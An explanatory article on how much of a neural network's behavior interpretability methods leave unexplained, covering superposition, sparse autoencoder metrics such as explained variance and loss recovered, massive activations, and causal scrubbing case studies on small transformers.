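# How much of a neural network's behavior interpretability leaves unexplained

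## What does it mean for an explanation of a neural network to leave something out?

In mechanistic interpretability, a branch of AI research, people take a trained neural network apart to find out how it arrives at its outputs. *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (Bereska and Gavves, 2024), a review, describes the field's aim as a complete specification of a network's computation, possibly one as explicit as pseudocode. Nobody has produced such a specification for a language model of practical size. Researchers instead have partial explanations, such as a few components that together carry out one task, or a list of the concepts active inside the network at one moment. Each leaves a remainder, which is whatever the explanation fails to account for, whether in the network's internal activity, the accuracy of its predictions or its behavior.

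### From tokens to a prediction

Most of this research concerns the transformer, the kind of network behind today's language models. A transformer takes in text split into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and assigns every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next.

Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, describe the steps in between. A lookup table, the embedding, turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers, each made up of attention and a feed-forward network, or MLP. Attention consists of several heads that work in parallel, each copying information from earlier tokens to the current one. The MLP processes each token position separately. It multiplies the vector by a matrix, applies a simple nonlinear function to each resulting number (these numbers are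 the neurons), and multiplies by a second matrix. After the last layer, an unembedding matrix converts the vector into one score per vocabulary token, and the softmax function converts the scores into probabilities.

Neither part of a layer overwrites the vector that it receives. Each adds its result to it. The running vector at each token position, which every layer reads from and adds to, is the residual stream. *A Geometric Perspective on Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models* (2026) puts the whole procedure into two lines:

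$$h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \Delta_\ell^{\text{attention}} + \Delta_\ell^{\text{MLP}}, \qquad p(\text{next token}) = \text{softmax}(W_U\, \text{LN}(h_L))$$

Here $h_\ell$ is the residual stream after layer $\ell$, each $\Delta$ is what one part of the layer adds, $W_U$ is the unembedding matrix, and LN is layer normalization, a rescaling step. The vector $h_\ell$ has hundreds of numbers in small models and tens of thousands in large ones. An activation is the vector that a network computes at one place for one input. For example, the residual stream after layer 20 at the seventh token of a particular sentence is an activation, and so is the output of a single MLP at that token.

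Training adjusts the network's weights so that it gives high probability to the tokens that come next in a huge collection of text. The loss measures how well this has worked by taking the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave the true next token, averaged over many tokens. A probability of 1 gives a loss of 0, one half gives 0.69, and one in a hundred gives 4.6, so lower is better. Interpretability researchers replace part of the model with their explained version of it, run the altered model on ordinary text, and measure how much the loss rises.

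Because the layers only add to the residual stream, the final score of each candidate token is also a sum. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) writes this sum with one term per attention head, one per MLP, and one for the input token itself. This sets aside layer normalization, which complicates the arithmetic without changing the idea. The sum is a complete account of the score, but almost nobody can understand it.

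A person can explain the smallest transformer without leaving anything out. With only an embedding and an unembedding, and no layers between them, it can at best learn which token tends to follow which. Elhage and Nanda give the example that "Obama" often follows "Barack". For a transformer with two layers of one attention head each, Ferrando and colleagues' expansion already has four separate paths from input to output, even if we ignore the question of where each head attends. Each further layer doubles the count, so twenty such layers would give more than a million paths, before counting the MLPs. Explanations start to leave something out when researchers want them to be short enough to understand.

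### Features and superposition

A person can learn very little from the raw numbers in an activation. Some neurons stand for one thing, as researchers initially hoped all would. For example, InceptionV1, an image classifier, has neurons that respond to curves. Such neurons seem to be rare in language models, where a typical neuron responds to several unrelated things. The residual stream has no natural axes to inspect, because rotating it, along with every matrix that reads from or writes to it, would leave the model's behavior unchanged.

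Researchers therefore look for directions. A feature is a property of the input that the network represents, such as "this text is in French", and researchers usually assume that each feature has its own direction in the space of possible activations. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, cite a result on word vectors in which subtracting "man" from "king" and adding "woman" gives a vector near "queen", as if gender and royalty were two directions. If feature $i$ has direction $w_i$ and is present with strength $f_i$, the activation is the sum $f_1 w_1 + f_2 w_2 + \dots$ The assumption concerns only how the network represents features, so the computation that determines whether a text is in French can be arbitrarily complicated.

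Researchers have no agreed definition of a feature, so they have no complete list of a model's features and cannot simply count how many an explanation has missed. The same paper considers three definitions. The first, "any function of the input", is too broad, since a mixture of cat and car would qualify. The second, "any property that humans understand", is too narrow, because a protein-folding system such as AlphaFold might rely on a chemical structure that no chemist has yet recognized. The paper adopts the third, a property to which a sufficiently large network would reliably dedicate a neuron, though it describes this definition as slightly circular.

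There may also be very many features. A space with $n$ dimensions has at most $n$ directions at right angles to one another, but the number of directions that are *nearly* at right angles grows exponentially with $n$. In superposition, a network uses such directions, which overlap slightly, to store more features than it has dimensions. Elhage, Hume and their coauthors observed this in a tiny network trained to compress five features into two numbers and then recover them. When all the features were always present, the network stored the two most important and dropped the other three. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, it stored four, in two opposed pairs. At 90%, it stored all five, arranged as a pentagon.

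Features arranged in a pentagon interfere with each other. Neighboring directions are 72 degrees apart, so a reading along one picks up about 0.31 of whatever is on its neighbor. A nonlinear step can filter out these small false signals if the features seldom occur together.

How much an explanation leaves out can depend on the method used to read the network. The survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with two features that are each on or off, independently, with probability $p$. The network stores only their difference, $h = f_1 - f_2$. One method reads a positive $h$ as the first feature being on, a negative $h$ as the second, and zero as neither. It fails only when both are on, because then $h$ is also zero. If $p$ is 1%, that happens for one input in ten thousand, and the method leaves about 1% of each feature's variance (how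 much it varies from input to input) unexplained. For the same network, the best linear formula leaves half of the variance unexplained, however rare the features are.

In another of the survey's examples, the activation loses information that no tool can recover. Three directions in a plane, 120 degrees apart, can represent three features perfectly as long as only one is on at a time. If all three are on with equal strength, they cancel to zero, so the activation is the same as when none are on.

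These are toy models, and according to the 2022 paper it is very unclear how much of its findings carries over to real networks. The evidence from trained language models is less direct. Shi and colleagues review experiments in which Gurnee and colleagues found small groups of neurons in the openly available Pythia models that jointly picked out a compound word, while each neuron also responded to unrelated phrases. Gurnee's team took this as a sign of superposition but did not try to show that the models represent more features than they have neurons.

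### Circuits and sparse dictionaries

One of the two main kinds of explanation of a neural network is a circuit, a subset of the network's components and connections that researchers claim carries out some behavior. Induction heads, which Elhage and Nanda's team found in two-layer attention-only transformers, are an early example. When "Harriet" appears in a text that already contained "Harriet Vane", an induction head finds the earlier occurrence and raises the probability of "Vane".

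To test a circuit, researchers ablate everything outside it, replacing the activity there with zeros, averages, or values from another input. Then they check whether the behavior survives. The explanation leaves out whatever the ablated parts contributed to the task. It also doesn't cover anything the network does on other tasks.

Sparse dictionaries start from the activations instead. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small separate network that rewrites an activation as a sum of a few entries from a large learned dictionary. Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Monosemanticity*, used one to extract interpretable features from a transformer with a single layer. For an activation $x$ the result has the form

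$$x = b + \sum_i z_i(x)\, d_i + e(x)$$

where $b$ is a constant vector, each $d_i$ is a direction in the dictionary, $z_i(x)$ is how strongly entry $i$ is active, and $e(x)$ is the error vector, the part of the activation that the sum fails to reproduce. An entry of the dictionary is a latent. Most latents are at zero on any given token. Training minimizes the squared length of $e(x)$ plus a charge for active latents, and the two goals pull against each other, since a longer sum can nearly always come closer to $x$.

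Eight months later, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) applied the method to Claude 3 Sonnet, then a commercial Anthropic model, in *Scaling Monosemanticity*. Their largest dictionary had about 34 million latents, including ones for the Golden Gate Bridge and discussions of brain science. On average, fewer than 300 were active on a token. The reconstruction explained at least 65% of the variance of the activations, leaving up to 35% in the error vector.

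Templeton and colleagues call their latents "features", as is common, but a latent is something the SAE learned and may not match anything the model uses. Shi and colleagues cite a caution from the team behind Gemma Scope, a public collection of SAEs for Google's Gemma models, that a dictionary with 30 million latents would not establish that there are 30 million features.

The two families have since partly merged. Researchers now build circuits whose nodes are latents, often using transcoders. A transcoder is a sparse dictionary trained to produce an MLP's output from its input, whereas an SAE reconstructs its own input. These circuits include error nodes, which represent what the dictionaries fail to reconstruct.

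### Explained part plus remainder

Any of these explanations fits one equation:

$$\text{model} = \text{explained part} + \text{remainder}$$

For an SAE, the explained part is the weighted sum of latents plus a constant, and the remainder is $e(x)$. For a circuit, the explained part is the network's output with everything outside the circuit ablated, and the remainder is the difference between that and the full network's output. The equation holds even for a bad explanation, because the remainder is defined by subtraction.

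The existence of an unexplained remainder is therefore no evidence about networks or about methods. An SAE with two latents for every coordinate of the activation, one for positive values and one for negative, can reproduce every activation exactly and leave no remainder. But it would have thousands of latents active on each token of a large model and would explain nothing. So the size of a remainder is informative only relative to the length of the explanation.

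The size of what an explanation leaves out is also hard to state as a single number. Shi and colleagues note that the literature calls the unreconstructed part of an activation "dark matter", and that researchers use the term for at least three quantities: the share of activation variance that is missing, the share of influence in a traced circuit that runs through error nodes, and the share of prompts for which the researchers found no satisfying explanation. These percentages can't be converted into one another.

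The remainder may contain features too rare for the dictionary to have learned, or structure that a short sum of directions does not represent well. The method itself also causes some of the remainder. For instance, the usual penalty on active latents grows with their strength, so training pushes the strengths down, and even a correctly identified direction comes out too weak in the reconstruction.

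A large remainder need not be important. In an experiment described in Shi's survey, Gurnee and colleagues (2026) separated a small component from a language model's internal vector for a concept. The component was built from directions that strongly affect which words the model produces, and it held a median of 6 to 7% of the variance. When they swapped it for the matching component of a second concept, the second concept appeared among the model's top five outputs in 59% of trials, compared with 5% when they swapped the rest of the vector. The exact figures deserve some caution because the model is proprietary and Shi knows of no replication.

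The unexplained part of a network can also matter a lot to its performance. Shi and colleagues report that when Marks and colleagues took a circuit built out of latents and removed the residual stream's error nodes, which represent what the latents don't explain, the circuit's performance collapsed.

Some researchers suspect that part of the remainder will never go away, because networks are irreducible. The word can mean three things:

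- A given method cannot express what the network represents, as when an activation is not a short sum of directions.
- No description much shorter than the network itself reproduces what the network does.
- Nobody can predict the network's output faster than by running the computation.

We can infer little about the other two meanings from evidence for the first. Several groups have found that reconstruction error seems to approach a floor above zero as dictionary size grows. Shi and colleagues stress that such a floor is an extrapolation for one kind of dictionary and doesn't prove that every possible method has one.

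The opposing guess is that the methods are young and better ones will explain what current ones miss. Results from Templeton and colleagues give it some support. Over the range they tested, an SAE's training loss fell roughly as a power law as training computation increased, and 65% of the latents in their largest dictionary never fired in a sample of ten million tokens, which suggests room for better training. But that loss combines reconstruction error with a penalty for active latents, so it can fall without better reconstruction, and it may level off beyond the tested range. How much do the best current explanations leave out, and does the remainder come from immature methods or from something in the networks that no short explanation can capture?

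## How is the explained share calculated, and why do the percentages disagree?

Reported figures for how much an SAE explains, such as 65%, 92% or 99.96%, depend on what the researchers measured and what they compared it with. The same SAE can score 98% on one formula and 10% on another. Some researchers measure how close the SAE's reconstruction comes to the original activation. Others put the reconstruction into the running model and measure how much worse the model then predicts text.

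### Variance in the activations

The fraction of variance unexplained (FVU) compares the SAE's error with the error of a trivial explanation that gives the same answer for every input, namely the mean activation:

$$\text{FVU} = \frac{\mathbb{E}\,\|x-\hat{x}\|^2}{\mathbb{E}\,\|x-\bar{x}\|^2}$$

Here $x$ is the activation, $\hat{x}$ is the reconstruction, $\bar{x}$ is the mean activation, and $\mathbb{E}$ is an average over many tokens. The FVU is 1 for an SAE that always outputs the mean and 0 for one that reconstructs every activation perfectly. Explained variance is 1 minus the FVU, so the 65% that Templeton and colleagues reported for Claude 3 Sonnet is equivalent to an FVU of 0.35.

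Researchers divide by different quantities. *Llama Scope* (2024), which describes a public collection of SAEs for Meta's Llama-3.1-8B, gives a formula for explained variance that divides by the squared length of $x$, without subtracting the mean. The average squared length equals the variance plus the squared length of the mean, so this denominator is larger than the variance whenever the mean is not zero. If the squared length of the mean is half of the average squared length, an SAE that leaves 30% of the variance unexplained scores 85% instead of 70%, and an SAE that always outputs the mean scores 50% instead of 0%.

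FVU also weights errors in every direction of the activation equally, though some directions may matter more to later layers. Suppose an activation has two numbers, with variances of 9 and 1, and the next layer uses only the second. An SAE that perfectly reconstructs only the first number explains 90% of the variance but loses everything the next layer uses, while one that perfectly reconstructs only the second explains 10% and does no damage.

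### Loss and the choice of baseline

Researchers directly measure the damage from an SAE's errors by replacing the model's activations with the SAE's reconstruction as the model runs and recording how much the loss rises. This increase, called the delta loss, is the main measure in *Gemma Scope* (2024), the paper on Google's SAEs for its Gemma 2 models.

A rise of, say, 0.4 is hard to judge by itself, so many papers convert it to a percentage, the loss recovered:

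$$\text{loss recovered} = \frac{L_{\text{baseline}} - L_{\text{explained}}}{L_{\text{baseline}} - L_{\text{original}}}$$

$L_{\text{original}}$ is the loss of the unmodified model, $L_{\text{explained}}$ is the loss with the reconstruction in place, and $L_{\text{baseline}}$ is the loss after an ablation. *Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders* (Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues, 2024) uses zero ablation, which replaces the whole activation with zeros. An SAE that always outputs zeros therefore scores 0%, and a perfect SAE scores 100%. The benchmark suite *SAEBench* (2025) and *Expander Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) use the same formula and baseline.

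Take an invented model with a loss of 2.0, which rises to 2.4 when we insert the explanation. Three possible baselines give three different scores:

| Baseline loss | Calculation | Loss recovered |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | (12 − 2.4) / (12 − 2.0) | 96% |
| 7 | (7 − 2.4) / (7 − 2.0) | 92% |
| 3 | (3 − 2.4) / (3 − 2.0) | 60% |

The explanation raises the loss by 0.4 in every row, so the model typically gives the correct next token about a third less probability (a factor of $e^{-0.4}$, or 0.67).

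A baseline loss of 12 is very easy to beat, since even guessing uniformly among 50,000 tokens gives a loss of 10.8. Zeroing the residual stream can do this much harm because it erases everything the earlier layers computed. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2024) points out that even an SAE that explains the model's behavior very poorly can get a high score against such a baseline.

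The percentages also can't be compared between different places in a network. Zeroing the output of a single MLP usually does much less harm than zeroing the residual stream, because the rest of the stream survives. Suppose a model's normal loss is 2, and it rises to 3 when an MLP's output is zeroed and to 12 when the residual stream is zeroed. An MLP SAE that raises the loss by 0.2 recovers 80%, while a residual-stream SAE that raises it by 0.4 recovers 96% despite doing twice the damage. *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) warns of this effect and recommends also publishing the raw losses with and without the SAE. *Gemma Scope* found consistently higher delta loss for residual-stream SAEs than for MLP or attention SAEs, which fits the warning. It conjectures that even small errors in the residual stream can matter a great deal, while fairly large errors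 in one MLP's output have limited impact.

Some researchers prefer milder ablations, which replace activations with their average or with values from another input. These lower the score but don't show which baseline is right, since each one keeps some of the model's information and discards the rest. Faithfulness scores for circuits have the same problem because they depend on how researchers ablate everything outside the circuit.

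When the baseline is this weak, scores also crowd together near 100%. One table in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) covers SAEs trained on 500 million tokens. Going from about 1,550 active latents per token to about 410 lowers loss recovered only from 0.967 to 0.919. Over the same range, a score for feature absorption falls from 0.629 to 0.288. (In absorption, a latent for a general property stays silent in cases where a more specific latent takes over.)

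### Compute-equivalent loss

Gao and colleagues proposed a measure that needs no ablated baseline. Language models reach a lower loss when developers spend more computation on training them. One can therefore ask how much training compute a model would need to do as well as the explained version. If $L(C)$ is the loss of a model trained with compute $C$, then

$$\text{compute-equivalent share} = \frac{C'}{C}, \qquad \text{where } L(C') = L_{\text{explained}}$$

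In the invented example, if each doubling of compute lowers the loss by 0.1, the gap of 0.4 equals four doublings, and $1/2^4$ is about 6%. So an SAE that recovers 96% of the loss against the harshest baseline leaves the model performing like one trained with 6% of the compute. Gao and colleagues' largest SAE for GPT-4 showed a similar split, scoring 98.2% against zero ablation and about 10% when measured by equivalent training compute.

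Returns to compute diminish, so a model trained with a sixteenth of the compute can still do much of what the larger one does, and the 6% is not the share of the model's abilities that survives. The figure also depends heavily on the slope of the curve. If a doubling of compute lowers the loss by 0.2, the same gap corresponds to 25% of the compute, and if it lowers the loss by 0.05, to 0.4%. Outsiders seldom know this curve, because they would need a series of similar models trained at different sizes. Two models with equal loss can also make different mistakes, so the explained version of a large model may not behave like a small one.

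### One direction can hold nearly all the variance

FVU doesn't require choosing an ablated baseline, but a few extreme tokens can distort it badly. Transformers often have massive activations, where a few entries of the activation vector are enormously larger than the rest at a few token positions. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (Delisle and Tan, 2026) describes them as outliers that early MLPs write into the residual stream and that cause attention heads to attend to particular tokens, often the first one in the text.

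Because variance is an average of squared distances, these outliers dominate it. The first principal component, or PC1, is the direction along which the activations vary most. In the middle layers of the ten models that Delisle and Tan studied, PC1 held between 70% and 99.9% of all the variance. An SAE reproduces this single direction almost perfectly. The variance in all other directions, which they call content variance, has its own FVU, and the total is a weighted average:

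$$\text{FVU}_{\text{total}} = w_1\,\text{FVU}_{\text{PC1}} + (1-w_1)\,\text{FVU}_{\text{content}}$$

where $w_1$ is PC1's share of the variance. In Qwen-2.5-7B, an open model from Alibaba, $w_1$ is 99.888%. The first term is close to zero, and the second is 0.00112 × 0.330, or 0.00037. The SAE therefore explains 99.96% of the variance while leaving 33% of the content variance unexplained.

The table gives Delisle and Tan's results for four of the models, with the rise in loss when they spliced the SAE in:

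| Model | Variance on PC1 | Total variance unexplained | Content variance unexplained | Rise in loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 96.9% | 0.44% | 14.1% | 0.081 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 96.7% | 0.83% | 25.5% | 0.089 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 99.9% | 0.04% | 33.0% | 0.115 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 69.3% | 6.7% | 21.7% | 0.080 |

By total variance, the Qwen SAE looks 180 times better than the Gemma-2-9B SAE, yet it does more damage to its model's predictions. Content variance gives a more sensible order for these four models, but it doesn't reliably predict the damage across all models. The SAE for Pythia-70M, a very small model, left only 11% of the content variance unexplained and still raised the loss by 0.176, more than any SAE in the table.

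The network still uses PC1, so Delisle and Tan subtract the PC1 component, train the SAE on what is left, and add the component back afterwards. For Qwen, this reduced the unexplained content variance from 33% to 22% and the rise in loss from 0.115 to 0.065. So PC1 had made the SAE itself worse, as well as making its score misleading. On the tokens with massive activations, the ordinary SAE had used about 63 of its 64 active latents for directions partly aligned with PC1. In the other models they measured this way, the error in the content fell by only 0.8% to 4.9%.

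The same direction, PC1, also distorts rankings of latents by importance, meaning how much the loss rises when one latent is set to zero. In GPT-2, 47 of the 50 most important latents had no counterpart in a second SAE trained from a different random start, compared with about 27 of 50 latents chosen at random. An SAE can rebuild PC1 from many different sets of latents that point partly along it, as long as their other components cancel. Removing one latent breaks the cancellation, and the loss jumps even if that latent represents nothing in particular.

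How much this problem affects published SAEs depends on preprocessing, so readers need to know the preprocessing to compare two FVU figures. Delisle and Tan found that the median ratio of content FVU to total FVU was about 99 for Qwen Scope and 2.1 for Gemma Scope 2, but only 1.02 to 1.05 for Gemma Scope, Llama Scope and OpenAI's GPT-2 SAEs. OpenAI's team had centered and rescaled each activation before encoding it. The GPT-2 SAE's ratio is 1.03 on the rescaled activations but 10.9 on the original ones. When Delisle and Tan dropped the roughly 0.8% of activations with extreme lengths, Qwen Scope's ratio also fell to about 1.03. In Llama-3.1-8B, leaving out the first position of each text cut PC1's share of the variance from 97% to 3%.

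The 33% does not establish a limit for sparse dictionaries, because Delisle and Tan used small SAEs trained on only five million tokens of Wikipedia text. The SAEs had four latents per activation dimension, with 64 active at a time.

### Better predictions from a worse reconstruction

Explained variance and loss can also rank two explanations in opposite orders. Poduval, Yeung and colleagues (2026) found such a case in *ReSAE* when they replaced several layers of a model at once. Each layer only adds to the residual stream, so much of what a later layer holds was already there in earlier layers. SAEs trained separately on each layer must relearn this repeated material.

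The method fits a linear map, plus a constant, that predicts a later activation from an earlier one. It then trains the later SAE only on what the map fails to predict. To rebuild the later activation, it runs the reconstruction of the earlier activation through the map and adds the SAE's output.

On Pythia-1.4B, a small open model, these SAEs explained between 78.0% and 86.4% of the variance, depending on how many active latents they allowed, while ordinary SAEs explained between 82.3% and 90.2%. Poduval and colleagues then replaced four layers at once. When they gave every SAE the clean activation from the original model, these SAEs had a lower loss than ordinary SAEs at every sparsity level. With 320 active latents, their loss was 2.398, compared with 2.260 for the untouched model.

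In normal use, though, a later SAE receives an activation that earlier replacements have already altered. In this harder test, the new SAEs did better on Pythia only with 160 or 320 active latents, and ordinary SAEs did better with the fewest. On Gemma-2-9B, with 160 active latents, the new SAEs raised the loss by 0.74 to 1.09 depending on the spacing of the layers, compared with 1.59 to 2.37 for ordinary SAEs. Even a rise of 0.74 roughly halves the probability the model typically gives the correct token. Delisle and Tan's much smaller SAE, at a single layer of the same model, raised the loss by only 0.08. A good score at one layer is therefore weak evidence that an explanation covering several layers will do well.

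Poduval and colleagues take the result to mean that their SAEs capture what the next layers compute with, rather than what the network merely passes along. The simple example with two numbers shows how that could happen. But their reconstructions are also longer explanations, because each later layer's reconstruction uses the latents of all the earlier replaced layers and a full matrix for each step. In Gemma-2-9B, each matrix has about 13 million entries. Nobody has interpreted these matrices, so part of the better loss may come from computation that remains unexplained.

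Gao and colleagues found a clean power-law relation between reconstruction error and the rise in loss when they held the number of active latents fixed and varied only the dictionary size. The relation broke in some cases, such as when they changed the number of active latents after training. Explained variance can therefore be useful for measuring progress among similar SAEs, even though it is a poor way to compare different kinds.

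Better reconstruction also does not guarantee more useful latents. *SAEBench* calls the trade-off between sparsity and reconstruction "necessary but not sufficient" for judging an SAE. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) compared ordinary SAEs with versions that kept some weights at or near their random starting values. The fully trained SAEs explained significantly more variance in all 30 comparisons. They did significantly better in only 21 of 30 on sparse probing, which tests whether a few latents can identify a concept, and in 20 of 30 on causal editing, which tests whether changing latents changes the model's output as intended.

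The tests of usefulness have weaknesses too. In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, Chanin (2026) checked the measures in *SAEBench* for random noise, agreement with known answers on synthetic SAEs, and ability to distinguish better SAEs from worse ones during training. He advises against using two of them and found the others noisier than researchers had assumed. Poduval and colleagues used both of the rejected measures. Their method did better on one in most settings, and ordinary SAEs usually did better on the other, so neither result adds much to the loss measurements.

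### Adding up the effects of latents

An SAE's reconstruction is a sum of latents, but their effects on the model's behavior need not be additive. For example, a behavior might survive if we remove either of two latents but disappear if we remove both. Testing them one at a time would then make both look unimportant.

Ma, Mei and Sala (2026), in *Behavioral Compositionality of Sparse Autoencoder Representations*, measured how often this kind of interaction matters. For each prompt they took the 16 most active latents, removed different subsets of them, and recorded a behavior such as the model's preference for the grammatically correct verb. They fitted a formula that gives every latent a fixed effect and adds the effects up. Their measure, the SAE Additivity Residual (SAR), is the share of the variation in behavior that the best such formula misses:

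$$\text{SAR}_1 = \frac{\text{variation in behavior that single-latent effects miss}}{\text{total variation in behavior}}$$

For the two backups, let the behavior score 1 if at least one latent is present and 0 if neither is. The best additive formula predicts 0.25 with neither latent, 0.75 with one and 1.25 with both. Each prediction is off by 0.25, and $\text{SAR}_1$ is one third.

To test whether reconstruction quality predicts these failures, Ma and colleagues compared six SAEs at the same place in Gemma-3 1B, a small Google model, on three behaviors. They computed FVU separately for each prompt and correlated it with two kinds of errors made with the additive formula: predicting the wrong direction of change in the behavior, and picking a subset of latents that did worse than the best available. FVU had almost no relation to these errors, with correlations from −0.114 to 0.028. The correlations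 for the additivity measure ranged from 0.199 to 0.430.

There are two reasons not to read too much into this contrast. The experiment kept each SAE's error vector in place whichever latents the researchers removed, so poor reconstruction could do little to cause mistakes directly. The additivity measure also has a built-in advantage, because it and the mistakes both reflect how badly the same formula fits. Still, the experiment shows that a low FVU is no guarantee of how latents act together.

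Simple addition still often worked well. Across 18 combinations of model and behavior, the additive formula's ranking of subsets had an average correlation of 0.978 with the true ranking, and including the effects of pairs raised it to 0.996. The correlation was only 0.587 when Ma and colleagues steered Llama-3.1 8B by adding combinations of 16 published latent directions while it answered difficult exam questions. Including pairs raised it to 0.779.

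### What an average hides

FVU and loss recovered are averages over many tokens, so very different explanations can have the same score. If the average loss rises by 0.4, the loss may have risen by 0.4 on every token, or it may have stayed the same on 95% of tokens and risen by 8 on the other 5%. On those 5%, a model that had given the right answer a probability of 50% would now give it less than 0.02%. Loss recovered would be 96% in both cases if the baseline was 12.

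In Delisle and Tan's measurements on Qwen-2.5-7B, about 1.9% of the tokens had activations of extreme length. The average squared error outside PC1 was 18 times as large on these tokens as on ordinary ones, so they contributed about a quarter of the total error. In GPT-2, the average error on extreme tokens was less than half that on ordinary ones. The average FVU doesn't show which of these patterns a model has.

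Errors on different tokens can also cancel in the average loss. Suppose the original model gives the correct token a probability of 50% in two places, and the explained version gives it 25% in one and 100% in the other. The average loss is 0.69 for both versions, so the delta loss is zero and loss recovered is 100%, even though the predictions differ in both places. To catch such changes, Gao and colleagues also measured the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which compares the model's whole set of next-token probabilities before and after the replacement. It is never negative for any token, so an improvement in one place can't cancel harm in another.

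A rare failure can barely change even this measure. If a behavior matters on one token in 10,000 and an explanation destroys it, adding 5 to the loss each time, the average loss rises by 0.0005. In the invented example with a baseline of 12, loss recovered would fall from 96% to 95.995%.

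## How much do circuits and causal scrubbing account for?

Researchers usually test a circuit on one narrow behavior by ablating the rest of the network. In 2022, Chan, Garriga-Alonso and colleagues at Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, generalized this practice into a procedure called causal scrubbing in *Rigorously Testing Interpretability Hypotheses Using Causal Scrubbing*.

### Swapping activations that should be interchangeable

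Their running example is a small network that receives three numbers and outputs true or false. Suppose researchers believe that part A of the network checks whether the first number is greater than 3, part B does the same for the second number, part D outputs true if either check succeeds, and part C is irrelevant. Causal scrubbing tests this belief as follows:

1. The researchers draw their hypothesis as a simple graph, with one node for each check and one for the combination. They match these nodes to A, B and D, and match nothing to C.
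2. They pick an input, say (5, 6, 7), and work backward from the network's output.
3. For each matched part, they find another input that gives the same value at that node of their graph. Since 8 is also greater than 3, they can run A on (8, 0, 4) and use that activation instead.
4. For C, they use the activation from a random input. They also randomize anything a matched part supposedly ignores, such as the third number on its way into A.
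5. They run the rest of the network on the swapped activations, repeat this for many inputs, and average the loss.

If the hypothesis is right, the swaps should barely change the loss, because they remove nothing the network needs. If A also depends on the third number, the swaps scramble that information and the loss should rise.

Causal scrubbing replaces activations with ones from other inputs, not with zeros or averages. Chan and colleagues chose this because they think researchers who call a part unimportant usually mean that its activation carries no relevant information about the current input, not that the network would work with zeros in its place. An activation from a random input keeps its usual size and variation but loses its connection to the right answer.

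Causal scrubbing takes a lot of computation because every path from input to output needs its own copy of the input, and the number of paths grows exponentially with the number of layers. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* (Miller, Chughtai and Saunders, 2024) describes the method as often intractable for this reason. Redwood's two case studies both use very small transformers.

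### Induction heads in a two-layer model

In one case study, researchers examined a two-layer transformer with eight attention heads per layer and no MLPs. Two heads in the second layer looked like induction heads. The researchers measured the loss only after tokens for which repeating earlier text tends to be a good prediction. This loss was 0.160, and it rose to 0.213 when they replaced the two heads' outputs with the same heads' outputs on unrelated text. They set out to explain this gap of 0.053.

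In the textbook account of induction heads, a previous-token head in the first layer copies information about each token to the position after it. The name "Dursley", for example, consists of the tokens "D", "urs" and "ley", so the position of "ley" records that "urs" came just before. When "urs" appears again, the induction head attends to that position and raises the probability of "ley".

An attention head compares a query vector at the current token with a key vector at each earlier token, and copies a value vector from the positions that match best. In the standard account of induction heads, the query and the value come directly from the tokens, and the key comes only from the previous-token head. The team tested each claim separately and then all three together. The combined hypothesis recovered only 35% of the gap, so the standard account missed about two thirds of these heads' effect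 on the loss.

The researchers then refined the hypothesis several times:

| Version | What changed | Query | Key | Value | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Textbook | Only tokens and the previous-token head | 51% | 79% | 90% | 35% |
| 1 | Typical attention of all first-layer heads | 76% | 86% | 97% | 62% |
| 2 | Last three tokens for queries and keys | 87% | 91% | 97% | 76% |
| 3 | Four first-layer heads left intact | 98% | 97% | 97% | 91% |
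| 4 | Three of those heads simplified, the fourth scrubbed again | 97% | 91% | 97% | 86% |
| 5 | Two kinds of position for the previous-token head | 97% | 94% | 97% | 89% |

The first refinement accounts for first-layer heads often attending to the current token, which changes that token's vector in a predictable way that an induction head can use. The second allows for longer matches, since a repeated "D" and "urs" together are better evidence for "ley" than "urs" alone.

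The third version scored highest, partly because it no longer explained the previous-token head and three other first-layer heads. It left them running exactly as in the original model. The fourth version treated the three other heads as if they always attended to the current token. These heads mostly attend to copies of that token, and because first-layer heads read only the tokens, attending to an earlier copy has the same effect as attending to the current one. This explanation was more informative, but the score fell from 91% to 86%.

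The 89% in the study's introduction comes from the fifth version, which is in an appendix. The previous-token head does not always attend to the previous token. In "I've" with a curly apostrophe, it skips the apostrophe and attends from "ve" to "I". So the team used a short rule about quotation marks, "a", "an", "to" and periods to sort positions into typical and atypical, and swapped attention patterns only within each group. They acknowledge that the rule is somewhat wrong.

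The 89% therefore applies to two heads, on selected tokens, in a tiny model. Scores were lower when the team measured the loss on all tokens. The hypotheses also mostly describe which information reaches the heads, with less detail on what the heads compute from it.

### A parenthesis checker that does worse than a constant guess

The other case study used a three-layer transformer, with two heads per layer, that classifies strings of up to 40 parentheses as balanced or unbalanced. The model was 99.99% accurate on randomly generated strings, with a loss of 0.0003. The team left out strings on which it struggles.

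Based on earlier work, the researchers believed that the model uses two tests to decide whether a string of parentheses is balanced. The first checks that the string has equally many opening and closing parentheses, and the second checks that no stretch running from any point to the end has more opening than closing ones. They thought that heads 1.0 and 2.0 (the first number is the layer, counting from zero) perform the first test and that head 2.1 performs the second. Both tests would rely on head 0.0, which computes the proportion of opening parentheses from each position to the end.

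| Hypothesis | Loss recovered |
|---|---|
| Heads 1.0 and 2.0 compare the counts, head 2.1 performs the second test | 88% |
| The same, but 1.0 and 2.0 also check that the string starts with "(" | 93% |
| Heads 1.0 and 2.0 get their information from head 0.0 | 88% |
| Head 2.1 combines separate checks at each position | 77% |
| The same, with a more accurate formula for the proportion | 84% |
| The detailed hypotheses combined | 72% |

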